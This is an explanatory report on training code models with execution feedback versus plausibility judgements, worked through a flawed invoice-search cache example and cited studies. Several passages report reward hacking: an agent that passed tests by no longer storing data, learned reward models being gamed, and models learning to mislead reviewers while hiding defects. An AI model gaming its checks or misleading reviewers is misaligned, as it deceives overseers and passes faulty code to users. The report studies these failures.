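# Execution feedback and plausibility judgement as training signals for code generation

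## Two training signals for code models

A code model is a large language model that writes and edits computer programs. Its developers first train it to predict text, much of it source code, and then improve it by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a programming task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score can come from execution feedback or a plausibility judgement. *Execution feedback* is any signal that comes from building or running the code, such as a compiler error, a test result, a crash, a running time or the program's behaviour in production. A *plausibility judgement* is a person's or another model's verdict from reading the code, without relying on running it.

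Professional programmers have long used both execution feedback and plausibility judgement, usually on the same piece of work. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change that colleagues can inspect. The colleagues mostly read the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, while a server runs the project's suite of automated tests. If all goes well, someone merges the change into the main code, and users eventually depend on it. Unlike ordinary review, training also involves an optimiser that works over many steps to raise the score, whatever the score measures.

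### A faster search with two faults

Suppose a company's invoice search is slow, and someone asks a code model to speed it up. The model proposes a cache, which stores earlier answers so the same work isn't done twice. The invoice archive holds only closed years and never changes, so a stored answer cannot go out of date. In this invented diff, a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign marks a removed one.

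```diff
+_found = {}
+
 def find_invoices(customer_id, text):
     """Search one customer's archived invoices."""
+    if text in _found:
+        return _found[text]
     rows = archive.search(customer_id, text)
-    return [summary(row) for row in rows]
+    _found[text] = [summary(row) for row in rows]
+    return _found[text]
```

The change compiles. It is short, its names make sense, and it follows a pattern most programmers have seen many times. It also passes the project's tests, which search the archive as a single customer.

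The change also has two serious faults. First, the cache stores each answer under the search text alone, without the customer's ID. If customer 17 searches for "printer" and customer 42 then does the same, customer 42 receives customer 17's invoices. A test with two customers would reveal this. Second, old entries are never removed, so each new search text uses a little more memory for as long as the server runs. A test suite that makes a dozen searches would not reveal this, but a server under sustained load would use more and more memory until it slowed down or crashed. Both faults are latent defects, meaning that they are present when the change is merged but only appear later, in use. They are also independent. Adding the customer's ID to the key fixes the first but makes memory fill faster, because there are more distinct keys to store.

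### From scores to a changed model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a widely used training method, for mathematical reasoning. The trainer gives the model the same task several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each word fragment partly at random. A verifier, meaning whatever does the scoring, gives each attempt a numerical score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage. It then changes the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

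Four attempts at the invoice task score 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The first attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training therefore makes the first attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the other three less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. The advantages add up to zero, so only differences in score within the group affect training.

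If all four attempts fail, the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model does not change. The same happens if all four pass, because the average is then 1.

The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, that is about 0.43, so +0.75 and −0.25 become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped this step, arguing that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. The arithmetic above follows their version. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong scores, the original GRPO update on a task points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its strength is exactly the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts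 succeed. For four attempts, that is 0.43 with one success, 0.5 with two, and 0 when all succeed or all fail.

Unanimous groups are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves one time in ten, groups of four are unanimous about 66% of the time and groups of eight about 43%. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for the usual group size of eight. To avoid this waste, *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has filled a batch with mixed ones. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks from existing code, keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

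Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks from their own company, Surge AI, with eight attempts per task. A thousand of the tasks ask for a change to a real code repository, and two sets of tests score the result. Fail-to-pass tests, which are hidden from the model, fail on the old code and should pass on the new. Pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the attempt passes, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. If any pass-to-pass test fails, the reward is zero, even if the attempt passes every fail-to-pass test. Partial credit is another way to avoid silent groups, since eight failed attempts can still earn different rewards.

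### Reward and correction

Tests became the standard way to evaluate code models some years before they became the standard reward for training them. Researchers used to compare a generated program with a reference solution, word by word. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that programs can do the same thing with different text, and that incorrect programs often closely resemble the reference. They proposed counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual functions. The reason they found most convincing was that human developers also judge code this way. Their benchmark, HumanEval, had 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Much of the later argument about execution feedback concerns how little such small test suites check.

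A plausibility judgement can come from a human reviewer, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a reward model, which learns to predict the score that a person or test suite would give. Agentic Rubrics, one of the systems that *CodeMidas* describes, scores a patch against written criteria drawn from the codebase and runs no tests. The two signals can overlap. CodeRL, an early system in the history that *SCOPE* (2026) gives, used test outcomes to train a critic that estimates whether a program works. Although the critic learned from execution, it scores new programs without running them, so its scores count as plausibility judgements.

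Either signal can be used as a reward or as a correction. A reward is used to update the model's parameters and need not appear in its input. A correction is given to the model as text before its next attempt, without changing the parameters, and can carry far more detail. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists forms ranging from a bare pass or fail, through compiler messages and failed tests with the expected values, to variable values midway through a run and suggestions in plain language. For the invoice cache, a reward would be the number 0. A correction could report that a search by customer 42 returned invoices belonging to customer 17, which is nearly enough to identify the faulty line.

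Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, combine both uses in one loop. Their model writes a solution to a competitive programming problem, and the system runs it on a small public set of tests. If any fail, the system adds the error messages and results to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three attempts in total. The reward is then +1 if the solution passes every test in a separate private set and −1 if it fails any. Keeping the sets separate matters because a model that sees the expected outputs could copy them into its next answer. The experiment also showed that using feedback is a skill a model may lack. Before the training, Llama 3.1 70B did little better with feedback (27.4% of the test problems solved) than with three independent tries (26.2%). After the training, it solved 40.1% with feedback and 30.3% with independent tries.

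Feedback from tests can help or hurt a repair model, depending on which model wrote the tests. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one model repair bugs from real open-source projects and gave it feedback from tests that a second agent wrote. The repair model resolved 61.2% of the tasks without these tests, 57.3% with tests from an agent built on the same untrained base model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. They also describe how a single agent that writes both the patch and its test can make the same mistake in both, so that the wrong patch passes the wrong test. For example, an agent that forgot about the second customer when writing the cache may forget again when writing the test.

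In Self-Refine, an early method of correction by reading, the same model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier findings that self-correction without outside feedback can make a correct answer wrong, and that longer critiques can contain more invented defects.

### Correctness, verdict and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities that are easily confused. The first is true correctness, meaning whether the code does what it should for every user and for as long as it runs. Nobody observes this directly for a sizeable program, so experimenters approximate it with large test suites or with experts who have no deadline. The second is the verdict of a person with limited time, which is what a pull request normally gets. The third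 is the score used in training, which may come from a test suite, a judge model or a reward model, and may approximate either of the other two. The invoice cache is incorrect, but a busy reviewer would probably approve it, and it would pass all the project's tests.

A signal can accept wrong code, which is a false positive, or reject correct code, which is a false negative. The invoice cache gives examples of false positives. A false negative would occur if a correct version of the search returned the same invoices in a different order and failed a test that required the old order, even though the order doesn't matter to any user.

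*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, defines the false positive rate as the share of *wrong* attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of *correct* attempts that it rejects. The false positive rate is easy to misread as the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which can be much higher. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts are correct, and that a test suite accepts all of these along with 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 28 attempts, of which 8, or about 29%, are wrong. At the same error rates, this share is larger on harder tasks because fewer attempts are correct.

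The two errors also have different consequences. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge to search for inputs that make a program fail. They point out that a mistaken acceptance can end a round of revisions before anyone fixes the fault, while a mistaken rejection can discard a working program. One valid input that breaks a program proves it wrong, but failing to find such an input does not prove it right. A failed test, if the test is sound, is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one.

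The signals give these verdicts on the invoice cache:

| Signal | Verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Accept | False positive |
| Tests with one customer | Accept | False positive |
| Quick reading of the diff | Probably accept | False positive |
| Reading that asks whose invoices the cache holds | Reject | None |
| Test with two customers | Reject | None |
| Sustained load, in a trial or in production | Reject, after hours or days | None |

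Execution and reading each produced some of the acceptances and some of the rejections. The good checks differ from the bad ones in that someone thought of the second customer or the thousandth hour. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether a verifier errs by accepting bad code or rejecting good code depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

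Training passes these errors on to the model. Suppose the four attempts at the invoice task are the faulty cache, a sound cache that includes the customer's ID and clears out old entries, and two programs that crash. The one-customer tests score them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training pushes both caches up by the same amount, +0.5. Adding one two-customer test changes the scores to 0, 1, 0 and 0. The faulty cache now has an advantage of −0.25, so training pushes it down, and the sound one has an advantage of +0.75. If the second attempt had included the customer's ID but never cleared old entries, it would have earned the same +0.75, because no test in the suite measures memory use.

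### "Plausible" in program repair

The older literature on automated program repair uses "plausible" in nearly the opposite sense from this report, where a plausibility judgement comes from reading code rather than running it. Repair tools of the 2010s generated many candidate patches and ran each one against a test suite. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) defines a plausible patch as one that passes every test in the suite, and a correct patch as one that has no latent defects and introduces no new ones. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that patches are called plausible because a test suite describes the intended behaviour incompletely, so a patch that passes every test in it can still fail a test outside it.

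The caution was justified. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts an earlier study by Qi and colleagues of three repair tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in which the overwhelming majority of test-passing patches were incorrect. Work on language models still uses the term "plausible" this way. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) reports Plausible@1, the fraction of bugs for which a model's first patch compiles and passes the full test suite. The invoice cache is plausible in both senses, since it passes the tests it was given and looks right.

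### Three positions

One camp would train mainly on execution feedback. For example, the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) rewards its coding agent with test results, some of them from tasks built from public pull requests, and uses no judge model. Another camp would rely mainly on plausibility judgement, as Agentic Rubrics does, because a reader of the code can judge things that nobody has written a test for. The third would combine the two, as R2E-Gym does by pairing a learned verifier with an execution-based one. The camps disagree about how often each signal is wrong, how its errors affect training, how much a reviewer can see in a diff, and what happens to the code once it is in use. They disagree most sharply about whether training a model to win reviewers' approval can hide defects that appear only in production.

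## The case for execution feedback

Advocates of execution feedback argue that a program's correctness depends on what it does, however its text looks. In *CodeRL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves a gap in how language models learn to code, because the models first learn to predict text without learning whether that text works. The rules of the programming language determine how each statement changes the program's variables, and running the program applies those rules exactly, whereas a reviewer reading the code has to work out the result in their head.

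Presentation also has no effect on execution results. A comment above the invoice cache that archived invoices never change might reassure a reviewer, but customer 42 would still receive customer 17's invoices, and a test with two customers would still fail. This matters more in training than in ordinary work, because a model can raise a reader's score more easily by writing a reassuring comment than by writing a correct cache.

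Running tests is also much faster than having people review code. In one training run reported by Gehring and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model went through 12,000 updates, with 1,024 new attempts for every four updates. It produced about 3 million programs in total, of which 1.48 million failed their public tests. At five minutes per program, a human reviewer would have needed about 128 years of full-time work to read them all. A judge model could also score 3 million programs, however, so this is mainly an argument against relying on human reviewers.

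### What each check can establish

Execution feedback includes checks that vary widely in strength. Compiling is the weakest check. It shows that the text is a valid program and, in a strictly typed language, that its parts fit together, so that a function expecting a date never receives a name. The cache is written in Python, where the equivalent check catches little beyond bad syntax.

An example test specifies one input and its expected output. A program that passes handles that input, but this is often weak evidence that it handles others. In the evaluation sets of CodeContests, the collection of competitive programming problems that Gehring and colleagues used, contestants can see between one and seven tests per problem, with a median of one. A program could pass a single visible test by printing the expected answer.

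Hiding the tests prevents that shortcut but doesn't make them cover more. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that passed the tests after making a database six times faster by no longer storing the data.

Developers can test far more cases by generating inputs, often at random and by the million, but nobody has worked out the right output for each one. Fuzzing, a common form of this testing, checks only for crashes and similar failures, so it doesn't need those outputs. Developers can also check a property that should hold for any input. For example, a compression program should always recover the original file when it decompresses its own output. Or they can compare the program with a slower one that they trust, which for the invoice cache could be the old search without a cache. Running both versions on random sequences of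 customers and search words would soon reveal a case where one customer is shown another's invoice.

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss that fault, because returning the wrong invoices doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

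Runtime monitoring means watching the program as it runs, in a load test or in production, for errors, slow responses or growing memory use. It would catch the cache's second fault. Its great advantage is that real users and real data produce situations that no test author had to imagine. But it covers only what has already happened, and someone has to choose what to watch. A chart of memory use would show the cache filling up but not what was on customer 42's screen. Monitoring is also awkward as a reward, because a training step needs its scores within minutes or hours and a leak may take days to show.

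### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument, written in a formal language, that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. A small checking program verifies each step. The checker doesn't run the program, so this isn't execution in the ordinary sense. It resembles execution in the ways that matter here, because the check is mechanical and concerns what the program does.

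In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he thinks writing proofs is among the best uses for language models. He argues that a model that invents nonsense does no harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified piece of code, so it is very hard to get a bad proof past it.

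Until recently, the obstacle to formal verification was labour. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) calls it the long-standing gold standard for software correctness, but too expensive for almost everyone. Language models began to change this in 2025. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter from the end of that year, reports a benchmark in which off-the-shelf models had to write code and a proof that it met a specification. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for writing verified programs. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

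*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. With the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software, so each already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team wrote a formal statement for each of 239 fuzz tests that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof system, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

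The advantage over fuzzing is coverage of every input under 64 MB. The number of distinct inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, and at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but a sound checker makes reading them unnecessary. Trying to prove that a program never crashes also appears to be a good way to find bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

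Another advantage of working on compiled code is that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. A proof about source code holds in practice only if the compiler translates that code correctly. Anthropic's proofs concern RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Leip presents a proof for a complete program on x86, which is harder to model but far more widely used.

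A proof's guarantee depends on the statement proved and on the model of the machine. Anthropic's machine model has one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while the program runs. OpenNET lists concurrency, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks not covered. A no-crash theorem would also do little for the invoice cache, because the program can give one customer's invoices to another and still exit normally. The theorem would miss the growing memory too if each run of the test made a single search and then stopped. To catch the invoice mix-up, someone would have to state that every invoice returned belongs to the customer who asked, and a person who thought of that could also have written the test with two customers. The proof would still be more useful than the test because it would cover every pair of customers and every order of searches.

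People who work in verification make the same point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a model to formalise a software library and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They accept that the bugs are real and call the workflow excellent for finding them, but they deny that such a run shows whether the code is correct, because the hard part has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but does not immediately feel confident on hearing that someone has formally verified a system, because people mean many different things by the phrase.

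One part of Anthropic's project suggests how proof and testing can complement each other. According to OpenNET, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. Comparing the results can reveal errors in the formal description that the proof can't detect.

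### From shaped rewards to plain test results

Researchers took several years to settle on test results as a direct reward. CodeRL (2022) scored each program by how far it got: −1 for failing to compile, −0.6 for an error while running, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. According to Gehring and colleagues, its developers also trained a separate model to correct wrong programs, but that model never saw the output of the failed run. PPOCoder (2023) added credit for resembling a reference solution in syntax and in how data flows between variables. RLTF (2023) could penalise the particular lines where an error arose.

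Rewards were shaped in these ways because the models of the time rarely passed every test and would have learned little from a bare pass or fail. The gains were still modest, and Jiang and colleagues judge that they failed to make reinforcement learning a compelling alternative to training on worked examples. A plain pass-or-fail reward became workable with stronger models. Gehring and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used one to train the more capable Code Llama and saw substantial improvement on hard contest problems.

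DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, switched from using test results indirectly to using them directly as the reward in well under a year. For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), it ran programs against tests and used the results to train a reward model, which then scored the code model's attempts. The company reasoned that raw pass-or-fail results would be noisy because some problems have few tests with incomplete coverage, and that a reward model trained on many such results should be more robust and generalise better. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it dropped learned reward models on reasoning tasks and went back to fixed rules, which for code meant running the program on predefined tests. Its reasons were that a learned reward model is open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process.

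Both reasons are based on real weaknesses, and the second doesn't refute the first, since the tests were no more complete in 2025 than in 2024. DeepSeek in effect concluded that, under heavy optimisation, errors in a learned score do more damage than gaps in a test suite. This conclusion is about how errors affect training, so it can hold even if the reward model is more accurate than the tests on an ordinary sample of programs.

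Recent training recipes run code at several points but also use other signals. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. They first train it on worked examples, including answers to about 165,000 coding problems, and then apply reinforcement learning largely one domain at a time. They separate the domains partly because tasks of the same type take similar amounts of time to check, which saves computing. One stage uses execution feedback while the model works as an agent on software projects, and another uses human feedback.

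The evaluation shows why execution appeals to people who train models. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, an automatic judge used the official tests to score the model at 439.28 out of 600, enough for a gold medal. For the corresponding mathematics olympiad, the team needed a former gold medallist to read the model's proofs, except for one with calculations so long that a language model graded it instead.

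Jiang and colleagues train at a typical scale. They use about 27,000 contest problems in batches of 128, with eight attempts per problem, so they score 1,024 attempts at each training step. In a run of at most 1,000 steps, they score up to about a million attempts and go through the collection nearly five times, using eight graphics processors. The Surge AI team whose method the previous section described also used eight attempts per task in 2026, on much longer tasks.

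### Learning to use an error message

RLEF, the method of Gehring and colleagues, gives the model the messages from failed public tests as well as a reward. One of their examples shows what the messages contribute. The model must write a program that takes two whole numbers, l and r, and finds the largest remainder from dividing one whole number in that range by another in the range that is no larger. For 8 and 26, the answer is 12.

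The model's first program printed half of r, which is 13 when r is 26. It failed the public test, and the system returned the input, the expected output and the actual output. The second program tried every possible divisor, which was correct but slow because r can be as large as a billion, and the system reported that execution had taken too long. The third program used the best divisor directly, which is the first whole number above half of r. Dividing 26 by 14 leaves a remainder of 12, and the program passed the public and private tests. The two messages showed that the first program was incorrect and the second too slow, a difference that a bare "wrong" after each attempt would have hidden.

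Gehring and colleagues add two smaller terms to the reward from the private tests. One subtracts 0.2 when a reply contains no valid code, because in early runs the model sometimes wrote invalid code in the turns before its last. The other penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. They train the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each score with a second model's prediction instead of a group average.

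The 8-billion-parameter model gained from this training, as the 70-billion one did. The share of test problems it solved with feedback rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. Its score on three independent tries without feedback fell slightly, from 11.8% to 9.7%, so it improved only at using feedback.

The trained models need far fewer samples. AlphaCodium, an elaborate system built on GPT-4, solved 29% of the problems by drawing 100 programs for each and submitting five. The trained 70-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% with at most three programs and one submission. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat a version of AlphaCode of about the same size, 16.0% to 13.3%, although AlphaCode drew 1,000 programs per problem. Part of this advantage comes from better starting models, since Llama 3.1 70B already came close to AlphaCodium before this training. Training also helps less when samples are plentiful,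 raising the 70-billion-parameter model only from 50.3% to 54.5% with 100 programs per problem and ten submissions. Gehring and colleagues read this as further evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

A model could score higher after several turns by using the feedback messages or just by trying something different each time. To separate these explanations, Gehring and colleagues replaced the true messages with messages from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The conversation still ended as soon as a program passed the public tests, so the model still received accurate information about whether it had passed. With the false messages, the trained models repaired far fewer of their errors, and the deficit grew with the number of turns. But the false messages only slightly changed how often at least one of ten conversations produced a correct program.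 The trained models therefore use the messages when they are useful and produce varied guesses when they are not. Before training, they did little of either and often returned the same program despite a message pointing out the error.

In another comparison, the model still had three tries and the same kind of reward during training, but only an instruction to try again replaced the messages. The 8-billion-parameter version then solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% when trained with the messages and 10.5% without either kind of training. On this benchmark, nearly all the smaller model's gain from multi-turn training depended on the messages. Imitation worked less well than reward. When Gehring and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model to reproduce the final answers from 313,639 successful conversations, its score hardly changed.

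### Repair with and without execution

Studies from 2023 had reported discouraging results for repair in general. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues had models explain why a program failed its tests and then rewrite it. According to Gehring and colleagues' summary, generating new programs worked about as well as repair for the same effort, only large models gave useful explanations, and further rounds of repair added little. The models had access to error messages, but repair was limited by how well they explained what those messages meant.

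In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions without any outside information, including whether the first answer was right. Accuracy tended to fall, because the models abandoned correct answers as well as wrong ones. The questions were not programming tasks, so the result applies to code only by analogy. The analogy is fair, because without a failing test to show that a revision is needed, a model reviewing its own code also has to guess.

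Later results qualify the pessimism about messages by showing that they help a model that has learned to use them, provided the tests behind them are sound. In 2024, models without special training still had difficulty using messages. On contest problems, GPT-4o solved 25.3% with three independent tries and 24.3% with three turns of feedback. RLEF then showed that training could make the messages a clear advantage. In the 2026 *ExecCritic* experiments, described earlier, tests from a strong model raised the repair rate and tests from a weak one lowered it.

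Self-criticism without execution has improved too. Gehring and colleagues describe SCoRe, a 2024 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reconsider its first answer and produce a better one without seeing test results in between, so it can work where nobody has written tests. They object that it gives up the information in execution feedback, which could also help a model in settings its training never covered, such as an unfamiliar library. A model can therefore be trained on execution results without using them to correct its answers, or use them for correction without having been trained on them.

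### Whether models learn what code does

Jiang and colleagues found that training a model on test results barely improves its ability to predict what a program will do. A larger improvement would be expected if running code were the right training signal. They gave models a program and an input and asked for the final value of each variable. Models trained on test results did only 4% better than the same models before that training, and both failed on a simple loop because they did not correctly track how the variables changed from one pass to the next.

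The other results vary by model. On a benchmark that asks what a Python function returns, training on test results raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 60.8% to 66.0% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 40.7% to 26.9%. Even the results for writing code varied with the training algorithm. On LeetCode problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 50.6% to 60.0% with GRPO but fell to 45.0% with PPO.

A plausible explanation is that a pass-or-fail result gives very little information about why a program passed or failed. A forty-line program may fail because of one line, but the reward lowers the probability of all forty. The model can raise its score by learning which kinds of program tend to pass, without learning to follow any program step by step.

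Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to get more training signal from each run. Their method, CodeRL+, turns programs that failed their tests into exercises. The model receives a failed program with an input and must predict the final value of every variable, and its reward is the share it gets right. The correct values come from runs that training already requires. With these exercises as 40% of each batch, the Qwen model scored 63.3% on LeetCode problems and 85.0% on predicting what functions return. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.4% on LeetCode, compared with 21.1% when trained on tests alone, and recovered its original level on prediction. Exercises that asked only for a program's final output helped less, which supports the view that the benefit comes from predicting intermediate values.

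These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may follow a loop more reliably. The result counts against pass-or-fail rewards more than against execution, because a more detailed record of the same runs fixed the problem. But it weakens the hope that a model trained on tests will also avoid faults the tests don't cover. To see that the invoice cache will fill the server's memory, a programmer has to imagine the variable `_found` still growing at the thousandth new search. That takes the same kind of reasoning as following a variable through a loop, which training on test results had hardly improved.

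## The case for plausibility judgement

Researchers who train on plausibility judgement argue that only some code has good tests, that a pass or a fail carries little information, and that tests miss much of what makes a change worth merging. They don't usually claim that reading code is more reliable than running it. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, call test results the current gold standard, even though they set out to do without them.

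### Scarce tests and sparse scores

To score an attempt on a real project by execution, a trainer has to build a Docker image (a packaged copy of an operating system with the right version of every library), then find the relevant tests and write scripts to run them and interpret the output. According to Zeng and colleagues, automated tools can do this for only a limited share of repositories. Many private, corporate or old codebases have no reproducible environment or thorough test suite.

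They don't say how many, but the sizes of two datasets give a rough idea. Ugare and Chandra (2026) report in *Agentic Code Reasoning* that SWE-Gym contains 2,438 runnable training tasks. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), who needed no runnable environments for *SWE-RL*, had about 11 million merged GitHub pull requests after filtering. Many of those pull requests would make poor training tasks, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

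Judging a patch by reading it saves the trainer from setting up an environment to run tests, but it is no faster than testing once that environment exists. In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, the agent took an average of 2,308 seconds to produce each patch. Scoring a patch took between 41 and 180 seconds, and the judge that read patches was slower than the tests.

Second, a pass/fail score cannot rank two attempts that both pass or both fail, so GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt gets the same result. Partial credit, as in Surge AI's training, helps with failed attempts but cannot rank two that pass every test. A reader can often tell which of two failed patches was closer to working, or which of two working ones is better.

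Readers can also judge things that no test measures. Suppose a user asks a model to speed up the invoice search, and it does so by returning only the 50 newest matches. Tests on customers with a dozen invoices each would still pass, although the user didn't ask for fewer results. The tests would also pass if the model wrote a new caching class when the project already had one, leaving colleagues with two to maintain.

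### Rubrics

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have one model write a checklist for each task and another mark patches against it. The first model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as an agent inside the repository. It has up to 30 turns to search files and trace function calls before it writes the checklist, which has four parts:

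- *File change* (four to eight items): the edits are small and in the right place.
- *Spec alignment* (three to six): the patch does what the issue asks.
- *Integrity* (three to six): the patch doesn't weaken tests or make sweeping unrelated changes.
- *Runtime* (three to six): the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). The second model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the checklist and the patch, and answers yes or no for each item. It doesn't see the coding agent's reasoning, because earlier work had found that seeing it can sway a judge. The patch's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies, S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is an item's weight and sᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

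A short checklist for the invoice cache might require that customers only ever receive their own invoices (weight 3), that old entries are cleared (2), that the patch changes nothing but the search (2) and that names follow the project's style (1). Suppose that four attempts all pass the one-customer tests. Those tests cannot separate them, but the rubric can:

| Attempt | Rubric score | Advantage |
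|---|---|---|
| Original faulty cache | 3/8 = 0.375 | −0.34 |
| Cache with customer ID, never cleared | 6/8 = 0.75 | +0.03 |
| Sound cache that also edits unrelated files | 6/8 = 0.75 | +0.03 |
| Sound cache | 8/8 = 1 | +0.28 |

Training would push the model away from the privacy fault and towards the sound cache. It would also penalise a memory leak and an untidy edit equally, because the checklist gives them the same weight. As with tests, whoever writes the checklist has to think of the second customer.

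Raghavendra and colleagues tested rubrics for choosing among finished patches. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked GitHub issues, each with hidden tests. Two open-weight models made 16 attempts at each issue, and each method picked one. The table gives the share of issues for which the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
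|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Similarity to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge that sees only the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Selecting patches with rubrics closed somewhat more than half of the gap between random and perfect selection. Rubrics also outperformed tests written by the same model and cost less, at about $0.29 per issue for the rubric and all 16 gradings, compared with $0.52 for the tests. The tests have to run and distinguish good patches from bad ones, while a rubric only has to list what should be true.

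To see how much exploring the repository contributed, Raghavendra and colleagues had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue alone. Results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to 36.6%, slightly below the result with a judge that had no checklist. They fell because the rubric items were less specific. For one issue, the issue-only rubric required a change to the file "that contains HTML generation logic", while the rubric written after exploring the repository named the class and the file.

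The model that writes the rubric matters even more. On Qwen3-Coder's attempts, rubrics from leading models reached about 54%, while those from Qwen3-Coder itself reached about 45% and those from Qwen3-32B about 43%. GPT-5 reached 50.2% by reading the patch without a rubric, so using a poor rubric can give worse results than using none.

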